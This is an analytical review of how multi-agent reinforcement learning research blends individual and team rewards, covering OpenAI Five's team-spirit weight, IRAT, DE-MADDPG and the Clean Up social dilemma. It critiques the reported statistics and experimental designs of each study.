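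To test the effect of τ, Berner and colleagues trained separate teams at different fixed values for about a week each. The team with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125. At ratings of 150 and 175, the team with τ = 0.5 had the largest lead over the standard setting of 0.3. These results fit the argument about noise, but Berner and colleagues could not repeat every run, so a small difference between two settings might be due to chance. Four runs with identical settings typically differed by about 2 points.

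The experiment doesn't show whether τ = 1 is best later in training. Berner and colleagues only hypothesize that it is, because τ = 1 rewards what they want the team to achieve. A rating of 175 is still 79 points below that of the version that beat the champions, and a team rated just 8.3 points higher than another beats it 80% of the time.

The original run raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0. Berner and colleagues then trained a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the final version of the game and the network. In Rerun, τ stayed at 0.3 for the first 13 days, by which time the system's rating had reached 210, and then rose to 0.8 over a day or two. They planned to raise it further to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's level before then and they stopped training.

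Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, even though its team weight τ never went above 0.8. This is weak evidence that 0.8 is better than 1, because OpenAI Five had spent ten months adapting to changes in the game and in its own design, while Rerun had the final design from the start. But the result shows that a team can reach this level without a final stage at τ = 1.

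The timing of the increase in τ may also matter. In Rerun, the heroes' rewards and skill rating fell once they began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops when it dies. The rating kept improving only when Berner and colleagues repeated the training without the weapon. They suspect, but did not test, that the original run avoided this problem because they added the weapon only after τ had reached 1. Since they added it in late November 2018, τ must have reached 1 within the first five months.

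They also tried choosing τ at random from four values for each game and letting the agents see the value. They hoped a mixture of selfish and selfless rewards across games would encourage the agents to explore different styles of play, but soon decided it wasn't helping.

### Objections to blended rewards

In *Individual Reward Assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticise two common ways of combining rewards. One is to add up all the individual and team rewards and split the total equally. The other is to add the team reward to each agent's individual reward.

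Their main concern is that the combined reward can teach the wrong objective. In their football experiment, a goal brings a team reward of 1 and ends the attack, while a completed pass brings an individual reward of 0.4. If a player receives the sum of both rewards, three completed passes bring 1.2, which is more than a goal brings. The player may then get more reward by continuing to pass than by letting the attack end with a shot.

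Smaller individual rewards would reduce this risk, but the designer then has to find the right weights, usually by trial and error, retraining the team each time.

Wang and colleagues also object that sharing rewards spreads one agent's penalties to the others. In their football experiment, a player that runs off the pitch loses 0.02. If four players split this equally, each loses 0.005, although three of them did nothing wrong. The objection also applies to OpenAI's team spirit, most strongly at τ = 1, where a death lowers every hero's reward by the same amount. It does not apply to a blend whose team part counts only goals, because one player's penalty never enters another player's reward.

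### A separate policy for each reward

The method that Wang and colleagues propose, IRAT, never adds the two rewards together. It works as follows:

1. Each player has two policies. The individual policy learns from the individual reward, and the team policy learns from the team reward.
2. The individual policies play the training games. They soon learn to keep the ball and shoot, so the team sometimes scores.
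3. The team policies learn from recordings of these games. Because a different policy chose the actions, training adjusts the weight of each one. If the individual policy shoots with probability 0.20 and the team policy with probability 0.22, for example, the shot counts 1.1 times.
4. Early in training, a penalty keeps the team policy close to the individual policy. Without it, the two could differ so much that most of the recorded games would have no effect on the team policy. The penalty shrinks as training continues.
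5. A second penalty, which grows during training, pulls the individual policy towards the team policy. The recorded games then contain more of the play that earns team reward.
6. After training, only the team policies play.

Both penalties use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Training also takes larger steps when an update moves the individual policy towards the team policy and smaller steps when it moves the policy away.

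Suppose the individual policy passes the ball 30% of the time in some situation and the team policy passes 50% of the time. If passing earns more individual reward than expected, the individual policy can raise its passing rate quickly, because this brings it closer to the team policy. If passing earns less than expected, the individual policy lowers its rate more cautiously.

When Wang and colleagues removed the growing penalty in step 5 in one task, the individual policies went back to maximizing only their own rewards. The recorded games became less useful for training the team policies, which improved less.

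### Helpful, misleading and conflicting rewards

Wang and colleagues tested IRAT on tasks that differ in how the individual reward relates to the team reward. They compared it with training on either reward alone, on their sum, and on the individual reward first and then the team reward. They also compared it with methods that used a single policy but estimated the value of each reward separately, or adjusted conflicting updates.

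| Task | Individual reward | Team reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five predators chase two prey | Approaching and touching prey | 20 when at least two predators touch the same prey | IRAT did best, followed by individual reward alone |
| Four agents search for two landmarks | Being near an undiscovered landmark | 10 for a landmark that at least two agents reach together | IRAT got past 10 per game, and no other method did |
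| Three agents attack a target | Approaching the target without colliding | 20 when all three reach it together | IRAT did best |
| Two walking robots carry a package | Staying upright and moving forward | Distance the package travels | IRAT did best |

In the landmark task, the individual reward can discourage agents from discovering landmarks. An agent's penalty is its distance to the nearest undiscovered landmark. Suppose two agents are 0.1 away from one landmark and 1.5 away from the other. As soon as they discover the first landmark, their penalty jumps from 0.1 to 1.5. Wang and colleagues found that agents held back to avoid this jump and got stuck. With IRAT, the agents discovered the landmark despite the larger penalty and earned more team reward.

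In the attack task, the two rewards conflict directly. The target is much smaller than the agents, so they tend to collide when all three reach it. The individual reward helps them find the target, but later discourages them from finishing the attack. Agents trained only on this reward completed fewer attacks as training went on.

Part of IRAT's advantage in the predator task came from how Wang and colleagues set up the individual reward. In the original version, they penalized predators for being far from their prey, and these penalties partly cancelled the positive team reward. When they instead rewarded predators for being close, agents trained on the sum of the two rewards earned more team reward, as did agents trained with several other methods. IRAT did well in both versions.

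### Goals in simulated football

The football experiment gives the best evidence that individual rewards should be temporary. Four outfield players attack in one half of the pitch against a team that follows fixed rules. They receive individual rewards for good passes and shots and for winning the ball back, and penalties for running off the pitch, going offside or losing the ball.

With IRAT, the team scored 6 goals per test game after 5 million steps, while every other method needed at least 20 million. But by the end of training, at 50 million steps, a team trained only on the team reward had caught up with IRAT. The individual rewards helped the players learn about four times as fast but did not improve the final score.

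Keeping the individual rewards lowered the final score. Players trained on them alone scored more goals at first than players trained on the team reward, but their scores fell after about 15 million steps as they found ways to earn more individual reward. Training on the sum of the two rewards also gave quick early progress but ended with a lower score than training on the team reward alone. The sum weights the two rewards equally, so it corresponds to τ = 0.5.

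With every method, the players learned to dribble into the penalty area and shoot, which was enough to beat this opponent. The fault in the passing reward did not make them pass endlessly, though the earlier calculation might suggest it would. The opponent's difficulty was only 0.05 on a scale that goes up to 1, so these results may not carry over to matches where the players need to pass. Wang and colleagues trained each method four times.

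Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the individual reward for the first 20 million steps and on the team reward after that, a blend whose τ jumps from 0 to 1. In football, the players began to score more after the switch. In the predator task, the agents gradually forgot what they had learned, because the team reward came too rarely to maintain their skills. They did not test a gradual increase like OpenAI's, so their results show that removing individual rewards suddenly can be harmful, but not how IRAT compares with raising τ slowly.

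IRAT replaces the weights on the rewards with several settings that control how the team and individual policies influence each other, and these settings also need tuning. For example, the penalty that keeps the team policy near the individual policy starts with a weight of 1 in the predator task, 1.5 in the walking task and 0.005 in football, and the designer must also choose how quickly that weight shrinks.

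### Separate value estimates for bodyguards

A less drastic change is to keep one policy per agent but estimate the value of each reward separately. Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) do this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Problems with Combined Individual and Team Reward*, where four simulated bodyguards escort a VIP past ten bystanders.

The team reward depends on the threat nearby bystanders pose, given where the bodyguards stand. For two bystanders with threat levels of 0.1 and 0.2, it is −1 + (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.2) = −0.28. If we treat these levels as independent probabilities, the reward is the negative of the probability of at least one attack. Each bodyguard also has an individual reward of −1 whenever it is too close to the VIP or too far away, and 0 otherwise.

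In the usual method, each bodyguard has one critic, which estimates the future value of a weighted sum of the two rewards. Sheikh and Bölöni report that learning then swings back and forth between the two goals. Their method, DE-MADDPG, works differently:

1. All the bodyguards share a team critic, which estimates the future team reward from everyone's observations and actions.
2. Each bodyguard has its own critic, which estimates its future individual reward from its own observation and action.
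3. The training program calculates how a small change in the bodyguard's action would affect each estimate, adds the two effects together and adjusts the policy accordingly.

If moving slightly left would raise the team estimate by 0.3 and lower the individual estimate by 0.1, the policy shifts left because the net effect is +0.2.

The table gives the average team reward per episode in four settings. Figures closer to zero mean better protection. The last column shows results for DE-MADDPG combined with two general improvements to the learning algorithm. One is meant to reduce overestimation of values, and the other trains more often on experiences the critic predicted badly.

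| Setting | Single critic, blended reward | DE-MADDPG | DE-MADDPG with both improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping mall | −7.59 | −6.27 | −4.87 |
| Random landmarks | −7.67 | −6.34 | −4.43 |
| Street | −3.43 | −2.66 | −2.13 |
| Red carpet | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Sheikh and Bölöni describe the gain as at least 50%, but they divide the reduction in threat by the new, smaller figure. Relative to the old figure, the full system reduced the threat by 36% to 42% in the first three settings, and DE-MADDPG without the improvements reduced it by 17% to 22%. The single-critic method also lacked the improvements, so only the smaller reduction fairly measures what a second critic adds.

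In the shopping mall, the bodyguards also kept their distance better with DE-MADDPG, earning an average individual reward of −0.30, against −1.44 with a single critic. Keeping a set distance from someone is an easy task, but the single critic seems to have made it hard to learn. On the red carpet, where a single bystander attacks, DE-MADDPG's individual reward was slightly worse (−0.31 against −0.20).

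### What the separate estimates optimise

DE-MADDPG no longer needs a weight on the team reward, which Sheikh and Bölöni count as an advantage. But adding the two effects without weights is the same as weighting them equally. If both critics are accurate, the policy moves in the same direction as it would if trained on the sum of the two rewards, which corresponds to τ = 0.5. Doubling the penalty for standing at the wrong distance would double its influence on the policy, just as in a blended reward.

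Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021) show in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that the expected return from a weighted sum of two rewards equals the same weighted sum of their expected returns. So estimating the two values separately doesn't change which policy is best, though it can make learning easier.

BAROCCO, a method from Ivanov and colleagues, combines individual interests with methods designed for a pure team reward. An ordinary learner estimates each agent's own value, while QMIX or COMA estimates the agent's contribution to the group. The agent then acts on a fixed mixture of these two estimates. Ivanov and colleagues usually measure the group's success by the sum of rewards, so their weights need converting to τ.

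In the survival game Eldorado, two agents gather food and water and can steal from each other. With one version of the method, one agent took all the resources when both optimized only the total value. The agents survived longest when they weighted their own value and the total equally (τ = 0.67). Agents trained directly on blended rewards did very badly. The only frequent reward was a penalty for dying, and an agent that died early no longer received its share of the other's penalty, so both learned to die quickly.

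Separate estimates did not always help, though. In a game where five agents harvest apples that grow back, training directly on the sum of everyone's rewards gave a larger harvest than BAROCCO. Ivanov and colleagues, who ran each experiment three times, suggest that the extra complexity can hurt performance.

The football experiment also included players with one policy and two value estimates, much like DE-MADDPG. They finished below players trained only on the team reward. Separating the estimates therefore doesn't correct the policy's goal, which stays wrong as long as the policy follows both estimates.

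### Which goal remains at the end of training

| Training method | What the agents optimise at the end |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | The average of all the heroes' rewards |
| Rerun | The same average with a weight of 0.8, plus each hero's own reward |
| Individual reward, then team reward | The team reward |
| Sum of both rewards | Both rewards |
| IRAT | The team reward, if the penalty in step 4 shrinks to zero |
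| DE-MADDPG | Both rewards |
| BAROCCO | Both rewards, unless the weight on the agent's own value is zero |

OpenAI Five's final objective rewarded the team for more than winning. At τ = 1, the heroes no longer competed with each other for gold, but the team still got a reward for it. At the start of a game, 1,000 gold raised every hero's reward by 1,000 × 0.006/5 = 1.2, so about 4,200 gold added as much reward as a win.

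Berner and colleagues reduced this effect by multiplying every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for every ten minutes of play. After half an hour, it took about 19,300 gold to match the reward for a win. Potential-based shaping guarantees that extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged, but OpenAI Five lacked this guarantee because the gold reward never disappeared and a hero kept it even after spending or losing the gold.

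With IRAT, the team policy's penalty falls to zero in the football and predator tasks, so by the end the policy learns only from the team reward. In the walking task, Wang and colleagues reduced the weight of the penalty from 1.5 to 0.5 and left it there. The penalty therefore still pushed the team policy to resemble a policy trained on individual rewards, which could keep it from reaching the best team result.

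A lasting individual reward is reasonable for the bodyguards. Sheikh and Bölöni included it because guards who crowd the VIP would break social norms, so keeping a suitable distance is part of the job. A football player's reward for passing has no such separate purpose, and in a match the designer would give up some completed passes for another goal.

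## Predators with their own preferences: a permanent blend in a shared task

In the football experiment, players who kept their individual rewards to the end of training scored fewer goals than players trained only on the team reward. Durugkar and colleagues found the opposite in two other tasks. Each of their agents has a preferred way of acting, and the team did better when the agents trained on these preferences throughout, even though success is measured only on the shared task.

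### Turning a preferred policy into a reward

The experiments concern ad hoc teamwork, in which agents that learned separately must work together without preparation. A preference is the policy that an agent would like to follow while it performs the shared task. Durugkar and colleagues record what this policy does in many situations and use the recordings twice:

1. Before training, each agent learns to copy the recorded actions. This step is called behavioural cloning.
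2. During training, a second network learns to tell the agent's actions from the recorded ones. The harder they are to tell apart, the more reward the agent earns. This method is called generative adversarial imitation learning.

Agent k then trains on

r_k = (1 − τ_k) × imitation reward + τ_k × task reward,

where each agent can have its own team weight. The task reward is the same for everyone, but it isn't an average of the individual rewards as it was in the Dota 2 formula. An agent's preference therefore has no weight in its teammates' rewards, and satisfying it adds nothing to the group's score. Ivanov and colleagues, who call this kind of blend cooperative reward shaping, build the shared part from the agents' individual rewards instead.

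### Surrounding prey and playing chords

In the first task, four predators chase one prey on a 10 × 10 grid whose edges wrap around. They capture it only by occupying all four squares next to it. Every predator receives 1 for a capture, −1 if 100 steps pass without one, and 0 otherwise.

This reward gives untrained predators very little to learn from. Four predators placed on the grid at random would surround the prey about once in 3.8 million attempts. A predator that waits beside the prey for a whole episode gets the same −1 as a teammate that wanders around.

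The four possible preferences are three hand-written policies from earlier research, all able to catch the prey, and random movement. *Empirical Evaluation of Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Pursuit Domain* (Barrett, Stone and Kraus, 2011) describes several such hand-written policies. A greedy predator heads for the nearest free square beside the prey. A teammate-aware predator may give up its square to a teammate that is farther away and move to another one. On a 5 × 5 grid, a greedy team takes 7.74 steps on average to catch the prey, and a teammate-aware team takes 7.41.

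In the second task, four agents each play one of 12 notes at every step. Only 48 of the 20,736 possible combinations are valid chords. The team earns reward for valid chords and is penalised for repeating or inverting the previous one. Each agent's preference is a policy that favours certain sets of chords.

With four preferences and four agents, there are 256 possible mixes, though only 35 are distinct for the predators because they are interchangeable. Durugkar and colleagues tested 23 mixes in each task with a wide range of team weights, training each combination nine times for the predators and eight times for the chords. They found that a blend did better than τ = 1 for all four agents, and that in each task one setting of the weights did best for a variety of mixes.

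The second finding matters because the first could partly be luck. If sixteen settings were equally good and only one of them had τ = 1 throughout, one of the other fifteen would rank first 94% of the time. Chance is a less likely explanation when the same setting wins with many different mixes.

### Searching for the best weights

Trying every combination of five values of τ for four agents would take 625 training runs. Durugkar and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which needs far fewer. After each run, a statistical model predicts the score for every untried combination of weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The next run uses a combination with a high predicted score or a very uncertain prediction.

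| Task | Training runs | Best team weights found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predators | 34 | 0.15, 0.09, 0.19, 0.35 | Capture in 17.68 steps |
| Chords | 29 | 0.98, 0.69, 0.95, 0.49 | Over three times the reward at τ = 1 |

In Schiff's article for the University of Texas, Durugkar attributes the improvement to agents "being a little selfish". The phrase describes the chord players reasonably well but understates the selfishness of the predators, which put between 65% and 91% of the weight on their own preferences.

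Durugkar and colleagues call 17.68 steps more than twice as good as their strongest baseline, so that baseline must have taken over 35 steps. They list the hand-written policies among their baselines, but those policies probably take fewer than 35 steps. If capture time grows in proportion to the grid's width, a teammate-aware team would need about 15 steps on the larger grid. This estimate is rough, and the prey may move differently in the two studies, but it suggests that the blend beat other trained teams and may not have beaten the policies it learned from.

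The chord result is also hard to interpret. A chord reward includes penalties, so its zero point is arbitrary, and the ratio between two such rewards depends on where zero is set. Scores of 1 and 3 have a ratio of 3, but if every score were 10 higher, the ratio would be about 1.2.

Both results come from the best of about thirty runs. If 34 runs differed only by chance, the best would still be about two standard deviations better than the average. The figure of 17.68 steps is an average over 100 episodes, which reduces the effect of luck in individual chases but not in training. Retraining several teams with the chosen weights would give a fairer estimate.

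### Do the preferences teach the task?

The simplest explanation for the improvement is that the predators learn how to do the task from their individual rewards. A predator that copies a greedy policy earns reward for stepping towards a free square beside the prey, whatever its teammates are doing, so it can learn a useful move long before the team has captured anything. The chord preferences provide similar guidance, because they come from policies that maximise variations of the task reward.

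"Selfish" is therefore a misleading word for these predators, which mostly prefer to hunt in their own competent way. In the public goods game, by contrast, a selfish agent keeps its money and the group loses. Willis and colleagues also found the best results below τ = 1 in the river-cleaning game Clean Up, but there an agent's own reward favours leaving the cleaning to others.

The result with random preferences is evidence against this explanation. Predators that preferred to move at random did worse overall, but still did better with an intermediate blend than with τ = 1. A random policy contains no knowledge of hunting, so the benefit must have come from something else.

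Perhaps it kept the predators exploring. An agent copies a random policy by taking every action about equally often. A reward for doing so resembles the entropy bonus that many learning algorithms include to stop agents from settling on one action too early. This reward could keep a predator from becoming lazy before the team has made its first captures. Training a team at τ = 1 with a larger entropy bonus would test this.

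A preference might also help by narrowing the search, since an agent that already favours certain actions has fewer alternatives to try. Durugkar and colleagues say they checked that this doesn't explain the effect. The check is in an appendix and the main text gives no figures for it, so it is weaker evidence than the result with random preferences.

Behavioural cloning complicates the comparison further. The published procedure applies it to every agent before training on the blend, but the paper describes the τ = 1 team in the weight search as having no previous preferences. If that team started from scratch, the blended team's lead includes the benefit of cloning. Training a team at τ = 1 from the same cloned policies would show how much the lasting individual reward adds.

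Incentives alone can't explain the gain. The inequality for τ only gives the condition under which preferences leave the best joint action stable, so by that account they can at best do no harm. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and their experiments and leave it for future work. The most likely explanation is that the preferences mainly help the agents learn, either by supplying knowledge of the task or, when they contain none, by aiding exploration.

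If so, a permanent blend may not be necessary. Durugkar and colleagues compare the preferences to a curriculum, in which agents practise simpler tasks first, but they keep τ fixed in their experiments. Raising τ towards 1 once the predators can hunt might work even better. The increase would have to be gradual, because the predators in the IRAT experiments forgot their skills after a sudden switch to the team reward.

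### Why the weights differ

The best weights are much lower for the predators than for the chord players, and one likely reason is that the predators earn the task reward less often. Four agents playing random notes for the 30,000 steps of training would hit a valid chord about 69 times, whereas predators moving at random might never surround the prey. The predators therefore depend more on their preferences for guidance.

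The preferences also conflict more in the chord task. Predators with different hunting styles all want to close in on the prey, but two musicians who favour different sets of chords can't both be satisfied at the same step, so at least one has to adapt. In the best chord team, two agents put 98% and 95% of the weight on the task reward, while the other two put 31% and 51% on their own preferences. The first two may be choosing notes that fit what the other two like to play.

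Comparing the weights alone can mislead, because each reward's contribution also depends on its size and how often it arrives. A predator receives imitation reward at every step but task reward only once. Suppose the imitation reward averages 0.5 per step over an 18-step chase. At τ = 0.15, and ignoring discounting, the preference contributes 0.85 × 9 = 7.65 and the capture contributes 0.15. If the designer doubled the imitation reward, τ would have to rise to 0.26 to keep the same balance.

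Small differences between agents' weights may mean nothing. If two predators have the same preference, swapping their weights produces an equally good team, so a search could just as easily have returned the two values in the opposite order.

### Tuning weights during training

A search with 34 runs takes much less compute than a full grid, but 34 times as much as training one team at τ = 1. The best weights may also change with the teammates. Repeating the search for all 35 distinct predator mixes would take 1,190 runs, which is impractical if agents are supposed to cooperate on first meeting. Durugkar and colleagues recommend their search only where the designer can adjust the weights, and suggest that future methods adapt the weights during an agent's lifetime.

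Xia and Herrmann (2026), in *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for teams with two shared goals, completing a task and saving energy. The designer fixes how much each goal matters to the team, but each agent has its own weights for learning, which the training program adjusts as follows:

1. Each agent updates its policy using its own weights on the two goals.
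2. The updated team plays again, and the program scores the result with the designer's weights.
3. The program calculates how a small change in each agent's weights would have altered the update and its effect on the team's score, and shifts the weights in the better direction.

An agent might temporarily concentrate on saving energy if this helps the team reach the designer's balance. Xia and Herrmann also let the weights change with what an agent currently observes. They measured how well the resulting policies covered the possible trade-offs between the goals. On four tasks, this version improved the measure by 0.4% to 1.6% over a version of COMA without individual weights. On three of the four, the gain was similar to the variation between runs or smaller, so these results are still weak evidence for adapting the weights.

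The benefit is clearer when agents need to take different roles. In *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained two agents to cover two landmarks, with individual rewards for approaching either one. If the landmarks are 2 apart and an agent weights them equally, its weighted distance to them is 1 anywhere on the line between them, so its individual reward gives it no reason to choose one over the other. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weighted distance falls from 1 at the midpoint to 0.2 at the first landmark.

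PCMA learns these weights from the team's results and adds a bonus for agents whose weights differ. The two agents came to prefer different landmarks and succeeded every time, compared with 80% for the best method that used equal weights. Learned weights also worked better than random ones, so having different weights was not enough by itself. Learning slowed when the bonus was too large.

PCMA was stable when the individual part had 0.1 or 0.2 times the weight of the team part, and unstable at 0.5. These settings correspond to τ = 0.91, 0.83 and 0.67, far above the best values for Durugkar's predators. The results are compatible because the rewards have different scales, which is also why a designer can't simply copy a good τ from another task.

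### Where the preferences come from

Recordings of a preferred policy are not always available. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026), each agent has its own evaluator, which compares two short stretches of play and picks the one in which that agent did better. A network learns a reward that predicts these choices. For example, if the network gives the two stretches total rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that the evaluator will pick the first with probability e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.73.

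Every agent then trains on the sum of all the learned rewards (τ = 1), so no task reward is needed. On three small cooperation tasks, the teams did about as well as teams trained on the true reward, though they learned a little more slowly and finished slightly lower on one. The evaluators were hand-written rules that favored, for example, shorter distances to landmarks and fewer collisions. As with the predators, the designer built knowledge of the task into the individual preferences.

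A lasting individual reward is better justified when the preferences belong to people. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) trains three models to label texts. Each model represents a group of human annotators who tend to agree with each other. A model's individual reward is 1 if its label matches the majority label of its own group, and the team reward is 1 if the models' majority label matches the majority label of all annotators. Training at τ = 1 would not directly reward a model for preserving its group's view.

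Training in this system keeps an answer only if its blended reward is at least 0.5, so τ has only three distinct settings. When τ is below 0.5, an answer is kept exactly when it matches the model's own group. When τ is above 0.5, it is kept exactly when the team is right. At τ = 0.5, either condition is enough. A finer search over τ would not help, because values on the same side of 0.5 keep the same answers.

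## Cleaning a shared river: blends where self-interest and group interest conflict

In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, Willis and colleagues found that agents did best when a small part of their reward stayed individual. Other experiments with the game help explain why sharing the whole reward is worse.

### An orchard that depends on a river

Half of the map is an orchard and the other half is a river. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it picks and nothing for cleaning. In the version that Radke and colleagues used, no apples grow while waste covers 40% or more of the river. Below that level, the chance of a new apple in each orchard cell rises steadily as the waste falls, reaching 5% per step when the river is clean. To remove waste, an agent must leave the orchard and aim a cleaning beam at a nearby part of the river. A second beam lets agents punish each other.

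Cleaning contributes to a public good but takes time an agent could have spent picking apples. The game differs from the public goods game in two ways. First, one agent cleaning alone may achieve nothing, because the waste can stay too high for apples to grow. Second, the agents need to divide the labour, because if everyone cleaned all the time, nobody would pick the apples.

### Twenty-one blends for six agents

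Radke and colleagues put six agents into three fixed pairs. Each agent trained on a weighted sum of its own reward, its pair's average reward and the whole group's average reward. The three weights add up to 1, and varying them in steps of 0.2 gives 21 blends. Radke and colleagues ran each experiment eight times, with all six agents using the same blend.

Fully selfish agents earned the least. The table compares four of the other blends. Because sharing only redistributes reward, the mean reward per agent measures how many apples the group picked.

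| Weights on self, pair, group | Share of own apple kept | Share of partner's apple | Share of another pair's apple | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 230.3 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 305.5 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 299.4 |

In the first row (τ = 1, full sharing), four agents typically cleaned while two picked about 700 apples each. In the second row (τ = 0.8, 20% self-interest), two cleaned while four picked about 600 each, and the mean reward was 33% higher.

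The descriptions of who did what come from one run per blend, chosen to show the most common behaviour. Four pickers with 600 apples each would give a mean of 400, well above 305.5. If 305.5 is an average over all eight runs, some of the other runs must have gone much worse, so the efficient division of labour was probably unreliable even with the better blend.

### Why four agents kept cleaning

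Under full sharing, the two surplus cleaners kept cleaning because of a failure of learning, not a lack of incentive to switch. Suppose one of them had become a competent picker. Three cleaners would have remained, and two were enough to support 2,400 apples in the other run. If the new picker had collected 600 apples without reducing the others' harvest, the total would have risen from 1,400 to 2,000 and every agent's reward from 233 to 333. This resembles the lazy agent problem, except that the surplus cleaners were busy with work that was no longer needed, rather than idle or free-riding.

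Twenty percent self-interest makes picking more attractive to a surplus cleaner. If it picks an apple that nobody else would have taken, it receives 0.33 instead of the 0.17 it would receive under full sharing. If it picks an apple that a teammate was about to take, it gains a net 0.2 instead of nothing. The larger reward for an extra apple makes a useful action easier to detect. The gain from taking a teammate's apple rewards selfishness, but it also draws surplus cleaners into the orchard, where some of them are needed.

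The same incentive could leave no one cleaning the river if it were too strong. Suppose two agents clean, four pick 600 apples each, and one cleaner considers joining the pickers. Assuming the five pickers would share the smaller harvest equally, we can calculate how much the harvest must fall for the cleaner to do better by continuing to clean.

| Weights on self, pair, group | Loss of harvest needed to keep an agent cleaning |
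|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | Any loss |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 23% |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 50% |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 63% |
| 1, 0, 0 | None is enough |

The pairs' behaviour fits these figures. When the pair's reward had a weight of 0.8, two of the pairs each settled on one cleaner and one picker. At a weight of 0.6, only one pair fully divided the work this way. In another pair, the agent that should have cleaned often picked apples instead. The four main pickers at this weight collected little more than 400 apples each.

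Four of the five best blends put a weight of at least 0.6 on the pair, including one in which the two partners shared all their reward and received no direct reward from the rest of the group. Sharing within a pair works because a cleaner's partner picks apples and the cleaner shares the reward for them. However, both members of the third pair picked apples and never cleaned. They were free-riding on the other two pairs, and nothing in their reward discouraged it.

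### Equality before and after sharing

Radke and colleagues also measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so a score of 1 means all agents receive the same amount. They report high equality for the best blends, but they calculate it from the rewards after sharing, which means full sharing scores 1 by definition.

With the round numbers from the runs described above, equality after sharing is 1 for full sharing, 0.93 for the blend with 20% self-interest, and 0.80 for pairs with a weight of 0.8. Before sharing, the figures are 0.33, 0.67 and 0.67. Full sharing produced the least equal distribution of apples before sharing because only two agents picked any. If the agents' owners divide the apples, the figures after sharing are the right ones. If sharing happens only inside the training program, the figures before sharing apply, because the cleaners' owners get no apples.

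### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Radke and colleagues trained 25 agents in five teams on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the advantage of partial sharing did not appear. Agents met at random and could see their partner's team. Sharing rewards with the whole group led every agent to cooperate with everyone, which is the best possible result.

Radke and colleagues tested agents that shared rewards only within their team, using nine combinations of the reward an agent gives up by cooperating and the probability of meeting a teammate. Under the one-round threshold, agents should cooperate in only one combination, but they learned to cooperate in five. In one of those five, almost all the agents also cooperated with members of other teams, whose rewards they did not share. Radke and colleagues suggest that less variable rewards and good experiences with teammates encouraged cooperation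 in general.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the group's total always rises when one more agent cooperates, so there can never be too many cooperators. Clean Up requires different agents to do different jobs, and full sharing gave them little guidance about who should do which.

### The credit assignment hypothesis

Radke and colleagues hypothesize that full sharing did poorly because credit assignment was weak, but they did not test this in that paper. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) develops the hypothesis with a simple model and further experiments.

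The model has two locations. An agent visiting the first, a switch, turns on a signal but earns nothing, and an agent visiting the second earns a reward if the signal is on. An agent on its own gets no immediate reward for using the switch and may never learn that doing so is useful. If it shares rewards with a teammate, it gets part of any reward the teammate collects while the agent is at the switch. Additional teammates make this more likely, so at first, sharing helps an agent learn to do unrewarded work such as cleaning.

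The benefit fades as the team grows, because the average of many agents' rewards settles close to a constant, whatever any one of them does. The follow-up proves that the shared reward carries no information about an agent's actions in the limit of an infinitely large team. The proof doesn't establish what happens with six agents. As in the earlier estimates, noise from teammates' rewards makes learning harder. Low variance is not a problem in itself, since a program can multiply the rewards by a constant.

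The experiments show the pattern at realistic sizes. In a version of the model with two extra, useless locations, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a team of two earned 66.5%. Larger teams did little better, and their agents visited the switch too often and the rewarding location too rarely, much like the surplus cleaners.

In Clean Up, the follow-up used one team with full sharing and varied its size. Teams of two and four had the highest mean rewards, with half of the agents cleaning and half picking apples. In a team of six, three agents cleaned, and two of these kept to the same stretch of river. A map of fixed size can feed only so many agents, which may explain why the mean reward falls in large teams. But it can't explain why two agents in the team of six cleaned the same stretch, or why six agents with some self-interest picked more apples in the earlier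 experiment.

A direct test would keep τ at 1 and give each agent a difference reward. A fourth cleaner whose work adds no apples would receive close to zero, while a picker would receive credit for hundreds. If these agents did as well as those trained on the blended reward, credit assignment would explain the gap. If they still fell short, the selfish incentive to go to the orchard would be the more likely explanation. Neither paper by Radke and colleagues includes this test.

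### A faster benchmark with nine games

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of nine social dilemmas that run on graphics processors, provides some indirect evidence. Clean Up trains at least 50 times faster there than in the software it is based on, so comparing many settings is practical.

Guo and colleagues describe each blend by the weight on another agent's reward divided by the weight on one's own. If this ratio is q, then

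τ = qn / (1 + q(n − 1)).

With seven agents, the number in their example code for Clean Up, the results are as follows.

| Ratio q | Team weight τ | Return in Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 1,260 ± 87 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1,780 ± 340 |
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 1,310 ± 410 |
| 1 | 1 | 970 ± 90 |

Agents earned almost twice as much with the best blend, which had a team weight of τ = 0.88, as with a common reward. The agents of Willis and colleagues also did best at 0.88, and Radke's best blend with six agents had τ = 0.8. In all three results, the best weight was well above 0.5 and somewhat below 1. However, each paper tried only a few weights, and the results are not fully independent because Willis and Du worked on two of the papers.

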